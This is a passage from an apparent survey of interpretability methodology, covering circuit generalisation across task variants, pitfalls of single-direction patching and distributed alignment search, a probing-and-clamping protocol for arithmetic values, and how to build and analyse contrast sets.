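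Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a less unified picture by changing the form of the task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people in place of two or with a passive sentence, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, the results for 136 pairs of variants were:

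| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to containers | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A failure here means faithfulness dropped by more than sampling noise, so the circuit may still work. Some drops were large, though. In the container task, one model's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 86 one-way results are ambiguous, since one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may only partly overlap. Only the seven failures in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms.

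These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The sequence task is the closest to their copying task, and all nine of its pairs worked both ways. The failures came from tasks where the variants changed the sentence structure, the number of items or their positions, whereas changing how common the tokens are alters none of these. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's templates do change the sentence, so their circuits may well reflect different mechanisms. But their main evidence is low overlap, which is a poor guide to function. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways. The better test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

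The evidence shows that a researcher can't assume a task has a single circuit, though some tasks may. Pooling prompts can hide the fact that there is more than one. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition and container questions, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on containers. The circuits found on each task separately scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms and still looked faithful. A claim about "the circuit" for a task is safer if it specifies the templates and alterations used to find that circuit.

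### When the pair is good and the patch still misleads

Copying a component's whole activation shows roughly where information is but not how the model encodes it. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction. They take a direction *v* of length 1 and change the activation on prompt B so that its value along *v* matches that on prompt A:

patched *h*(B) = *h*(B) + [*v*·*h*(A) − *v*·*h*(B)] *v*

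Even if the output changes to match prompt A, the model may not store the difference along *v*. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes a number *x* as input, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it would affect the output.

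Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, even though the patch left the third value unchanged. The patch added half of the difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to the second value, which is normally inactive.

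Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in GPT-2 Small, with prompts that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the known circuit. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

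| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that can't | 0% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but copying them along one direction removed almost half of its preference. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output eliminated most of this reduction. At least three quarters of the MLP's dimensions have no effect on its output, because it computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. A direction learned from the running total after layer 8 reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

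In their *Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third hidden value of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine one. Only 20% of its effect survived, so it would fail the test too. That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as the formula above requires, preserves the whole effect, but it does the same for the supposedly illusory direction. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden values exchanges the roles of the two directions.

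Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that patching in MLP layers of GPT-2 Small changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift from one component matters even if the prediction stays the same, because several components contribute to the answer.

The reply is right that such directions are facts about the network, and that a direction can be genuine even if it includes inactive dimensions. But the disagreement matters less for a claim about what the model normally uses. When copying the whole component does nothing and copying one direction inside it does a lot, the patch has probably created a combination of activations that ordinary prompts don't produce. The component may instead have effects that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.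 Better prompts can't fix the problem, since these already differed only in the order of two names. Patching the whole component as well takes little extra work and can reveal it.

### Controls for a flexible search

DAS also uses the model's output in training, which gives it an advantage but makes its results hard to interpret. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) measured how much this matters by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 grammar tasks built from minimal pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method learns a direction from 400 examples and is scored by how far patching along that direction moves the model from one continuation to the other, measured as a log odds-ratio.

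The control task keeps the same two groups of inputs but changes the continuations to "dog" and "give". There is no reason to expect the model to connect a plural subject with "give", so success mostly reflects the flexibility of the method. Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score.

| Model | DAS, score | Probe, score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
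| Pythia 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest effects, but in the two larger models it was less selective than an ordinary linear probe. Much of its advantage in effect size came from its ability to make the models produce arbitrary outputs. As with the original control tasks, high selectivity doesn't rule out a confound.

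A more flexible method makes arbitrary outputs even easier to produce. DAS comes from a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. For the indirect-object task, one variable might be the position of the repeated name. Researchers score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

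DAS allows only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a map exists between any network and any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs always give different activations, and that for each possible output there is an activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and return an activation that leads to that output, so the computation that the researcher attributes to the network happens in the map.

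Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task in randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing. They also found maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Powerful probes have a similar weakness.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but only by assuming that models store information linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match on the indirect-object task as training progressed. A researcher could therefore fit the same kind of map to a trained model and an untrained copy, and count only the trained model's advantage as evidence of what it learned.

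## A full protocol for values the model computes

Arithmetic suits minimal pairs well because a researcher can change one digit and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Suppose Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and then uses 13. A model may answer 47 without writing 60, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether it computed 60 as an intermediate step.

Researchers usually look for such a value with a probe on the activations near the point where the answer begins. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024), for example, takes high probe accuracy for a step's result to mean that the model calculated that step. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested what the successes and failures of such probes show. The main models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, which are standard transformers, and Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times. Shalev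 Merin pre-registered most of the experiments, fixing the decision rules before running them.

### A digit that ordinary probes miss

The simplest value a model could represent is a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin took 77 word problems and made ten versions of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting a set's average activation from each of its ten activations removes whatever the versions share. A probe trained on the resulting differences could usually identify the digit in problems left out of its training, while an ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, usually couldn't.

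The table gives accuracy at the last token of the prompt, and guessing would score 0.10. Ranges show accuracy across different layers or loops, and single figures in the second column are averages over them.

| Model | Probe on minimal pairs | Ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
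| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The last column comes from a different set of test questions, on which the minimal pairs scored between 0.79 and 0.96. Even the 0.52 is a favorable figure, because it comes from the model's best layer, and no other layer scored above 0.29.

The digit is hard to read because changing it moves the activation only a little, while changing the question moves it a lot along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was 5–7% of the spread between questions. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe read both numbers almost perfectly. A probe's failure to read a value at the end of a word problem is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent.

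This doesn't make the minimal-pair probe a better detector, because it needs other versions of the same question, which someone monitoring a model won't normally have. Shalev Merin also found the gap only for copied digits. In small transformers trained on bare arithmetic, an ordinary probe read a computed value about as well as minimal pairs did. Nobody has made the comparison for computed values in a language model.

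A successful probe is also ambiguous. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the benches in a nearby park and varied either their number or their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe scored 0.96–1.00 on the number and 0.99–1.00 on the colour, again at the last token. Changing the number of benches almost never changed the first token of the model's answer. Since even irrelevant details can be decoded at the last token, a probe that predicts a sum may be relying on copies of the two numbers being added.

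### More than copies

The protocol consists of five questions about a candidate value. Is it more than copies of the inputs? Does it follow the operation in the problem? Is it more than a generic mixture of the inputs? Does it rank first among the possible combinations? Does the model use it?

The digits 3 and 4 illustrate the question about copies. If an activation is only a code for the first digit plus a code for the second, the activations for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, because each pair has each digit once in each place. No linear probe can then put both sums of 7 on one side of a threshold and the sums of 6 and 8 on the other. If a probe does separate them this way, the activation must contain an interaction between the digits, as in the earlier example of France, Italy and their capitals.

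With more digits, copies of the input digits alone can sometimes predict a sum better than chance. Shalev Merin therefore trains the same kind of probe on the input digits, calls its accuracy the "copy ceiling", and counts only the accuracy that a probe on the activations achieves above that ceiling. The basic idea comes from *Conditional probing*, which measures what activations add for a probe that already has the baseline information. Most of the tests use remainders after division by 5, because the ordinary last digits of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* are always both odd or both even.

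A similar baseline works for other concepts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, scores published probes against a "floor", which is how well simple features of the input predict the same labels. The share of the remaining range that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and Garg sets it to 1 for the published language-model probes. One study reported probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier given only short word or character sequences from the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. In contrast, a truth probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the floor was only 0.49, so it recovered 94% of the range between floor and ceiling. The wording of the statements can't explain that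 result, although the likelihood of each statement still might.

### Following the operation

An activation can combine two digits without adding them. If it has a separate code for every pair of digits, a probe can read *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and any other function of the pair. Shalev Merin found a mixture of this kind when Ouro-1.4B was about to answer bare additions. The probe's accuracy was 0.37 above the copy ceiling for *a* + *b* and 0.46 above it for *a* − *b*, although the model only had to add.

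The "operation swap" checks for this with twin problems that differ only in whether a friend gives Maya stickers or takes them. On the plus problems, *D*₊ is the score for *a* + *b* minus the score for *a* − *b*. On the minus problems, *D*₋ is the reverse. The test statistic is their average:

*I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋) / 2

If an activation favours differences by 0.05 whatever the operation, then *D*₊ is −0.05, *D*₋ is +0.05 and *I* is zero. A positive *I* means the favoured combination changes with the operation.

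The original version of the test used probe accuracies as the scores, and it failed its positive control. Shalev Merin ran it on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote a sum or difference that it nearly always got right. The value must have been available by then, but *I* was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05. The activation encoded the pair of digits in such detail that probes could read even random functions of the pair with an accuracy of 0.99–1.00, so the right combination could barely score higher.

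The replacement removes the copies from the activations and measures how much of the remaining variance each combination explains. It requires the average advantage, *I*, to be at least 0.30 times *N*, where *N* is the share of variance that the needed combination explains. Both *D*₊ and *D*₋ must also be positive. So if the needed combination explains 10% of the variance, *I* must be at least 3 percentage points.

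The protocol uses a threshold of 0.30 to rule out generic mixing. Shalev Merin created 420 sets of synthetic activations that contained copies of the digits and a generic mixture of them, but no sum or difference as such. Their highest ratio of *I* to *N* was 0.19, and the threshold is one and a half times that, rounded up. None of 420 new sets passed. On new positive controls, the ratio was 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, so both passed. Shalev Merin substituted Mistral for a smaller Qwen model that had answered too few problems correctly for its test to count, but had already fixed the statistic by then.

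How a value ranks among combinations of the inputs doesn't affect the verdict, because the way models encode numbers can make some combinations easier to read than others, but it can still weaken a claim. In two studies of Ouro-1.4B with problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, *a* + *b* ranked first in one and second in the other, behind *a* − *c*.

### Clamping a value without its copies

To test whether the model uses a value, Shalev Merin extends the single-direction patch from the previous section to several directions that together encode the value. A "clamp" repeats this patch at several layers, because later layers can otherwise restore the original value. The clamp's gain is the percentage of pairs in which it produces the predicted output, minus the percentage for a clamp on random directions. The value counts as used if the gain is at least 10 percentage points and its confidence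 interval is above zero. It counts as unused if the interval is entirely below 2 points. The positive control is to replace the whole activation.

The clamped directions come from average activations, so they can include copies of the inputs. Suppose *b* is the sum of two digits. Problems where *b* is 7 will have larger digits on average than problems where *b* is 2, so the average activations for the two values will differ in those digits as well as in *b*. Clamping *b* then also replaces part of a copied digit, and the model may redo the addition with the new digit.

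To prevent this, Shalev Merin removes the components of *b*'s directions that lie along the copied digit's directions. When Qwen2.5-7B answered two-step problems directly, clamping *b* without this step changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 28–35% of pairs, depending on the position. Removing the components along both the copied digit's and the answer's directions reduced this to 1–3%.

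However, removing a confound's directions can also remove the value. The subtraction left only 35–54% of *b*'s directions. Shalev Merin tested a similar clamp on five small transformers known to use an intermediate value. When the subtraction left 26–44% of that value's directions, the clamp detected that use in only three. The drop to 1–3% therefore shows that the original 28–35% was poor evidence that the model uses *b*, but not that the model doesn't use it.

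### Positive controls for the tests

A negative result means little unless the test could have come out positive. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a test that failed this requirement. The test measured whether directions lie in a "moral" subspace. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, even directions computed from moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for the refusal direction at that token therefore couldn't show that refusal is separate from morality.

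Checking that a test rejects bad candidates isn't enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) named SAE features after the next token most associated with their activity. Its selection test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. But of the features it accepted, only 45% specifically affected predictions of the named token when removed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The other 55% may have the wrong names, or the removal test may have missed their effects. Only a positive control on the removal test can help distinguish these explanations.

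Shalev Merin's clamp passed several positive controls in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value and position | Clamp produced the predicted output | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| A number the model is about to write | 61% | 0% |
| A number it has written and needs four tokens later | 81% | 0% |
| An unwritten country, at the city's name | 79% | 0% |
| The same country, at the last token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

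The first two rows are easy cases, because the value is either the next token or already in the text. The country is a stricter test, because the model has to recall it without writing it. Shalev Merin asked the model for the capital of the country where a given city is located. Clamping the country's directions at the city's last token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, and replacing the whole activation there did so in 85%.

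The last row is the study's clearest example of a value that is readable but unused. From layer 12 onward, a simple classifier could identify the country from the last token's activation with an accuracy of 0.92–1.00. Yet replacing that entire activation at layers 8, 12 and 16 never changed the answer to the other capital. The model apparently used the country at the city's name instead. A researcher who probed only the last token would have found the country at a position where the model didn't use it.

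All five small transformers computed an unwritten value and used it eight tokens later. The clamp detected this in all five when its subspace kept enough of the value's directions. The operation swap was positive wherever the value was present, even at positions where the model didn't use it, so it tests what the activations contain and can't replace the clamp. It also gave one false positive in 270 new sets of synthetic activations.

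### Does Ouro-1.4B work out the sum?

Ouro's extra loops might work like a hidden chain of thought. When Ouro has to answer directly, its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. But nearly all of the gain comes in the second loop, where Ouro also improves on benchmarks without arithmetic, so accuracy can't settle whether it works out intermediate values.

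Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form *a* ± *b* − *c* and examined the model just before it wrote the last digit of the answer. The operation swap was positive there, with a ratio of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.25 recalibrated for these problems. But the needed combination explained less than 1% of the remaining variance, and the advantage on plus problems was barely above zero.

Even this signal may not be an intermediate value. In Maya's case, *a* + *b* is 60, but so is the answer plus *c*, since 47 + 13 = 60. Because the two are always equal, no set of labels can show which one a probe is reading. A real running total should appear before the model reaches *c*. Shalev Merin looked for one at the end of the sentence that gives *b* and found no clear sign of it, although the model might hold the total elsewhere or too faintly to detect.

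The test of use was inconclusive. Clamping *a* + *b* changed the digit to the predicted one in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, a gain between the two thresholds. The original analysis classified the value as unused because clamping *a* − *b* had at least as large an effect. Shalev Merin later ran that comparison on the small transformers and found that it had little chance of detecting a value that the model used.

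### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

The second application was to a published claim about when models compute. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the chain of thought began, the best probes had 50.5% accuracy for *B* and 17.9% for *A*. After it began, accuracy for both exceeded 97%. Patching activations in the chain changed the final answer, while patching the problem statement had only a limited effect. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute the sub-answer while writing the chain.

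Shalev Merin's results on copied digits weaken the probing half of this argument. On the same kind of problem, a similar probe scored only 0.59 when reading one of the digits being added at the last prompt token, while minimal pairs scored 1.00. Under the 90% rule, the model would not represent that digit at that token, even though the digit is a copy of the input.

The weaker tests in the protocol suggested that the model computes the sub-answer before it writes the chain. Combinations of the two digits were readable at 0.12 to 0.38 above the copy ceiling before the chain began, and a clamp that included the copied digit changed the sub-answer the model wrote in 30% of pairs. Removing the copied digit from the clamp reduced this rate to 2%, and the operation swap gave an unclear result. When the model writes a chain, the protocol can't determine whether it has already computed the sub-answer.

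The most informative experiment had the model answer without a chain, and it used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. A simplified pair looks like this:

| Problem | Sub-answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| *a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |

Shalev Merin ran the first problem but replaced some of its activations with those from the second. The replacements covered every layer but the last, at the five tokens between the end of *b*'s equation and the token just before the answer. If those tokens carry the sub-answer separately, the model should compute 2 + 5 and answer 7, which is the answer to neither problem. Copying a finished answer would still give 6.

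The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When Shalev Merin replaced the activations at the token of the digit that differed, the model gave it in 88–90%, so the model could produce this answer when the patch was in the right place. This is good evidence that, in direct answers, the model does not carry the sub-answer by itself past its equation. The experiment needed only whole activations and a pair for which each explanation predicted a different answer, without a probe or a learned direction.

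This doesn't rule out every early computation. When the two problems in a pair had different answers, the same replacement produced the second problem's answer in about 8% of cases. That is below the protocol's threshold, but the model may begin to form the final answer slightly early. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the "=" sign, the last of the five tokens. The results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about the sub-answer, but that conclusion is mainly about problems answered with a chain of thought, and these were answered without one.

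One researcher did all of this work, on small-number arithmetic in models of at most about 7 billion parameters, and no other team has repeated it yet. Some of the rules also changed during the research. In the early Ouro studies, *a* + *b* beat the best competing combination by 0.118 when the pre-registered threshold was 0.15, and the next study lowered the threshold to 0.025. Shalev Merin reports these changes and marks which analyses came after the results, so readers can discount them. The operation swap also requires a target that is a known function of inputs the researcher can vary, and researchers have no such formula for fear or deception.

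## How to build a good contrast set

When a concept has no formula, the evidence depends on how carefully researchers choose and edit their texts. Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's activations along which texts by unsure speakers score high and texts by confident speakers score low. The direction may track the speaker's uncertainty, or it may only track hedge words like "maybe" and "perhaps", which unsure speakers often use.

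### State the claim and its rivals

If a direction might track either uncertainty or hedge words, the first step is to find cases where those two explanations predict different results. Both predict a high score for an unsure speaker who hedges and a low score for a confident speaker who doesn't. Their predictions differ for an unsure speaker who doesn't hedge and a confident speaker who does. The unsure speaker should score higher if the direction tracks uncertainty, and the confident one should score higher if it tracks hedge words.

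Hedge words won't be the only confound. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) recommends that a dataset's creators list the phenomena it should test before they edit any items. For a direction, the list should also cover length, topic, layout, sentiment and the source of the texts. A classifier trained only on the words in the original texts can help extend the list, because its most heavily weighted words show what else separates the two sets.

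Some confounds are also evidence for the concept. People often say "maybe" because they are unsure, for example, so researchers studying uncertainty have to decide what they mean by it. If they mean that the speaker sounds unsure, hedge words are part of the concept and the model isn't wrong to respond to them. If they mean that the speaker doesn't know, a response to "maybe" from someone who does know is evidence against the claim that the model represents uncertainty.

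### Choose a design

Single pairs are enough if one edit can change the target property and leave every listed confound alone. If a confound can vary independently, a factorial design is better, as in Devbunova's crossing of evaluation with exam format. For the invented example, one scenario could look like this:

| Speaker | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | I forgot the train times. Maybe take the early one. | I forgot the train times. Please take the early one. |
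| Certain | I checked the train times. Maybe take the early one. | I checked the train times. Please take the early one. |

In the bottom row, "maybe" only softens advice. The team would need many such scenarios, with varied wording to show whether the speaker knows, because "forgot" and "checked" also affect the model in other ways.

If a concept comes in degrees, the prompts can vary it in steps, as with the doses in the Tylenol prompts. For uncertainty, a speaker could have last checked the train times today, last month or ten years ago, with no hedging words in any version. The score along an uncertainty direction should rise steadily as the information gets older. Sentences where age has no bearing on certainty, such as when someone last painted a fence, can help check whether the direction is responding to the distant past instead.

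Every contrast set also needs pairs in which the wording changes but the concept stays the same. Replacing "I forgot the train times" with "The train times have slipped my mind" should barely change the score. These pairs show how much wording alone affects the score, so the team can compare that with the effect of changing the concept.

The number of kinds of situation also matters. Keeman wrote scenes for each emotion in six kinds, such as financial betrayal and medical failure. Keeman argues that with three or fewer, researchers can't cleanly distinguish a response to an emotion from a response to one kind of situation.

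### Write the edits

Templates give the most control over wording. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet et al., 2026) used automatic word swaps to test whether small language models had learned what verbs mean. A program replaced each sentence's main verb with another of similar frequency and the same grammatical form, so "You can sit out here by me" became "You can try out here by me". This produced 140,000 pairs for each of four collections of text. However, nobody checks the individual sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that some swapped verbs may be acceptable.

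Models trained on one collection were also tested on pairs made from another. Accuracy was high only when the training and test collections matched, so the swaps probably didn't leave a flaw that a model could detect regardless of its training collection. The models may still have learned patterns specific to their training collection more than the meanings of verbs.

Edits written by people are more natural but take longer to produce. Gardner and colleagues prefer experts to crowd workers, and found that for many benchmarks, about a week of one person's work was enough to produce roughly 1,000 edited items. They also advise against looking at a model's outputs while editing, because this fits the set to that model's quirks. Ma and colleagues did use the model's outputs when they searched for counterexamples. This is a good way to refute a claim, but it can't show how often a feature fails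 on ordinary text.

Language models can quickly write fluent edits, but they leave artifacts that are easy to miss. When Devbunova used a model to rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions, it filled in the answers to some of them. The probe classified 55–70% of the rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards. This artifact hid part of the effect, but another could just as easily create a false one. It helps to have the model rewrite both members of every pair, so that the artifacts it tends to leave appear in both.

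Recorded speech allows closer pairs than text does, because the words can stay the same. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) paired recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence with two different emotions. Even these pairs can differ in loudness, so Peng and Nuchged also checked how well simple acoustic measurements predicted the emotion.

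### Line up the tokens

For patching, the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with the edited words in the same position. Otherwise the patch may copy the activation for a noun onto a verb. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which drops pairs with unequal token counts by default and can also pad one prompt with neutral tokens. Dropping pairs is safer for the measurement, but it may leave mostly common words in the set, since tokenizers split rare words more often.

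In the train example, "please" replaces "maybe", so all four versions have the same number of words and the same ending. The team would still have to compare token counts, because the model's tokenizer might split "forgot" and "checked" differently. When edits differ in length, an identical ending at least lets the researcher read the activation at the same final token. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) ends each restaurant review with a short prompt that leads the model to describe, for example, the food, and takes the activation at the last token.

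Before searching for a circuit, CircuitKIT also checks whether the model usually gives the right answer. If the model can't do the task, it has no mechanism for the pairs to reveal.

### Check that only the target changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is a good example of a validated set. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each said about the food, service, ambience or noise. A worker might have to make the comments on the food negative, or remove them, while keeping everything else the same. The full set has 15,089 texts, and the edits cost about $3,200 at 25 cents each.

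Five workers then labelled each text as positive, negative or not mentioned for each of the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended label in 99% of cases. Labelling all four aspects also shows whether an edit changed an aspect it should have left alone. Two texts count as an edit pair only if their labels differ for exactly one aspect.

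The team ran two more checks that other projects could copy. The first compared 176 pairs of edits made from the same original with the same goal, and most pairs differed by no more than one star in their ratings. The second trained a classifier to tell ten of the editors apart. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the edits showed little personal style.

The labels don't cover every difference between paired reviews. One published pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By majority label, only the ambience changed, from negative to not mentioned, yet the overall rating went from one star to five. Many edits also changed most of the characters in a review. The pairs are well matched on the four aspects but not on length, vocabulary or general tone, so a probe could use any of these.

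For the train example, raters who don't know the purpose of the study should judge how sure each speaker is and how polite, formal and cheerful each text sounds. If they rate the speaker who checked the times as less sure when the advice begins with "maybe", the hedge changes the target property too, and the design can't fully separate the hedge from the speaker's certainty. The team should then rewrite those scenarios or use the ratings in place of the labels "unsure" and "certain".

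### What CEBaB showed about explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues built the set to test methods meant to explain how a concept affects a model's output. Each edit pair shows how a model's prediction changes when, for example, the review describes worse food. A method has to estimate that change from the original review.

They compared six methods with a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the two predictions. The table shows some of the results for a BERT model trained to predict star ratings. For the error in direction, 0 is perfect and 1 means the estimated change is unrelated to the real one. The error in size is the gap between the sizes of the estimated and real changes.

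| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Removing the concept's directions (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity to a concept direction (TCAV) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two methods based on linear directions did poorly on at least one measure. TCAV learns a direction that separates texts with and without the concept, then measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. It did no better than random guesses. INLP estimated the direction of the change about as well as the baseline but was worse than random guesses on its size. The comparison favours the baseline, which knew which change the editor had made and used predicted labels for all four aspects. Still, without the edit pairs, nobody could have measured how far these estimates were from the real effects.

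Results on a later benchmark suggest that the ranking of methods depends on who writes the edits. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) specified in advance how concepts such as age, education and work experience influence one another, then had GPT-4o write texts from the resulting values. To make a pair, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same outline and invented author. In earlier work on CEBaB, explanations based on a language model's edits had beaten matching methods. On the new texts, these explanations had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB favors methods that imitate human editing.

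However, their pairs aren't always minimal. In their data on job applicants, gender affects education, so changing gender can change education too. Letting education change is right for measuring the total effect of gender, but a researcher who wants to know whether a direction tracks gender itself has to keep education fixed.

### Treat the pair as the unit of analysis

The analysis of a contrast set should start from one difference per pair, *dᵢ*, which is the score of the member with the target property minus the score of the other member. The estimate is the average of the *dᵢ*, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n* for *n* independent pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on the same questions.

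Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If scores have variance *σ*² in each class and correlation *r* within pairs, the difference between paired scores has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, this variance is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated texts, so 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as 1,000 unmatched texts of each kind.

An AUROC that pools all the texts ignores how they are paired. If the target property always raises the score by 0.1, while the topic shifts scores with a standard deviation of 1, the direction ranks every pair correctly, but its pooled AUROC is only about 0.53. For monitoring, though, the pooled AUROC is the relevant measure.

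Pairs from the same template are not independent. If each template supplies *m* pairs whose differences have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average difference is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be if the pairs were independent. With 20 templates, 50 pairs from each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so the 1,000 pairs give only as much precision as about 93 independent ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

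The remedy is to resample whole templates when estimating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) provides free software for paired and clustered comparisons. New templates usually help more than extra pairs from old templates, which add little.

### Fix the analysis in advance

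A model with dozens of layers and many token positions offers hundreds of places to look for an effect. Before seeing any results, the team should write down the layer, the position, the score, the rule for excluding pairs and the result that would count as failure. It should also estimate how small an effect the set could detect. Keeman's earlier set had only four scenes for each combination of emotion and situation. One analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.009 between cosine similarities, but the actual gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005.

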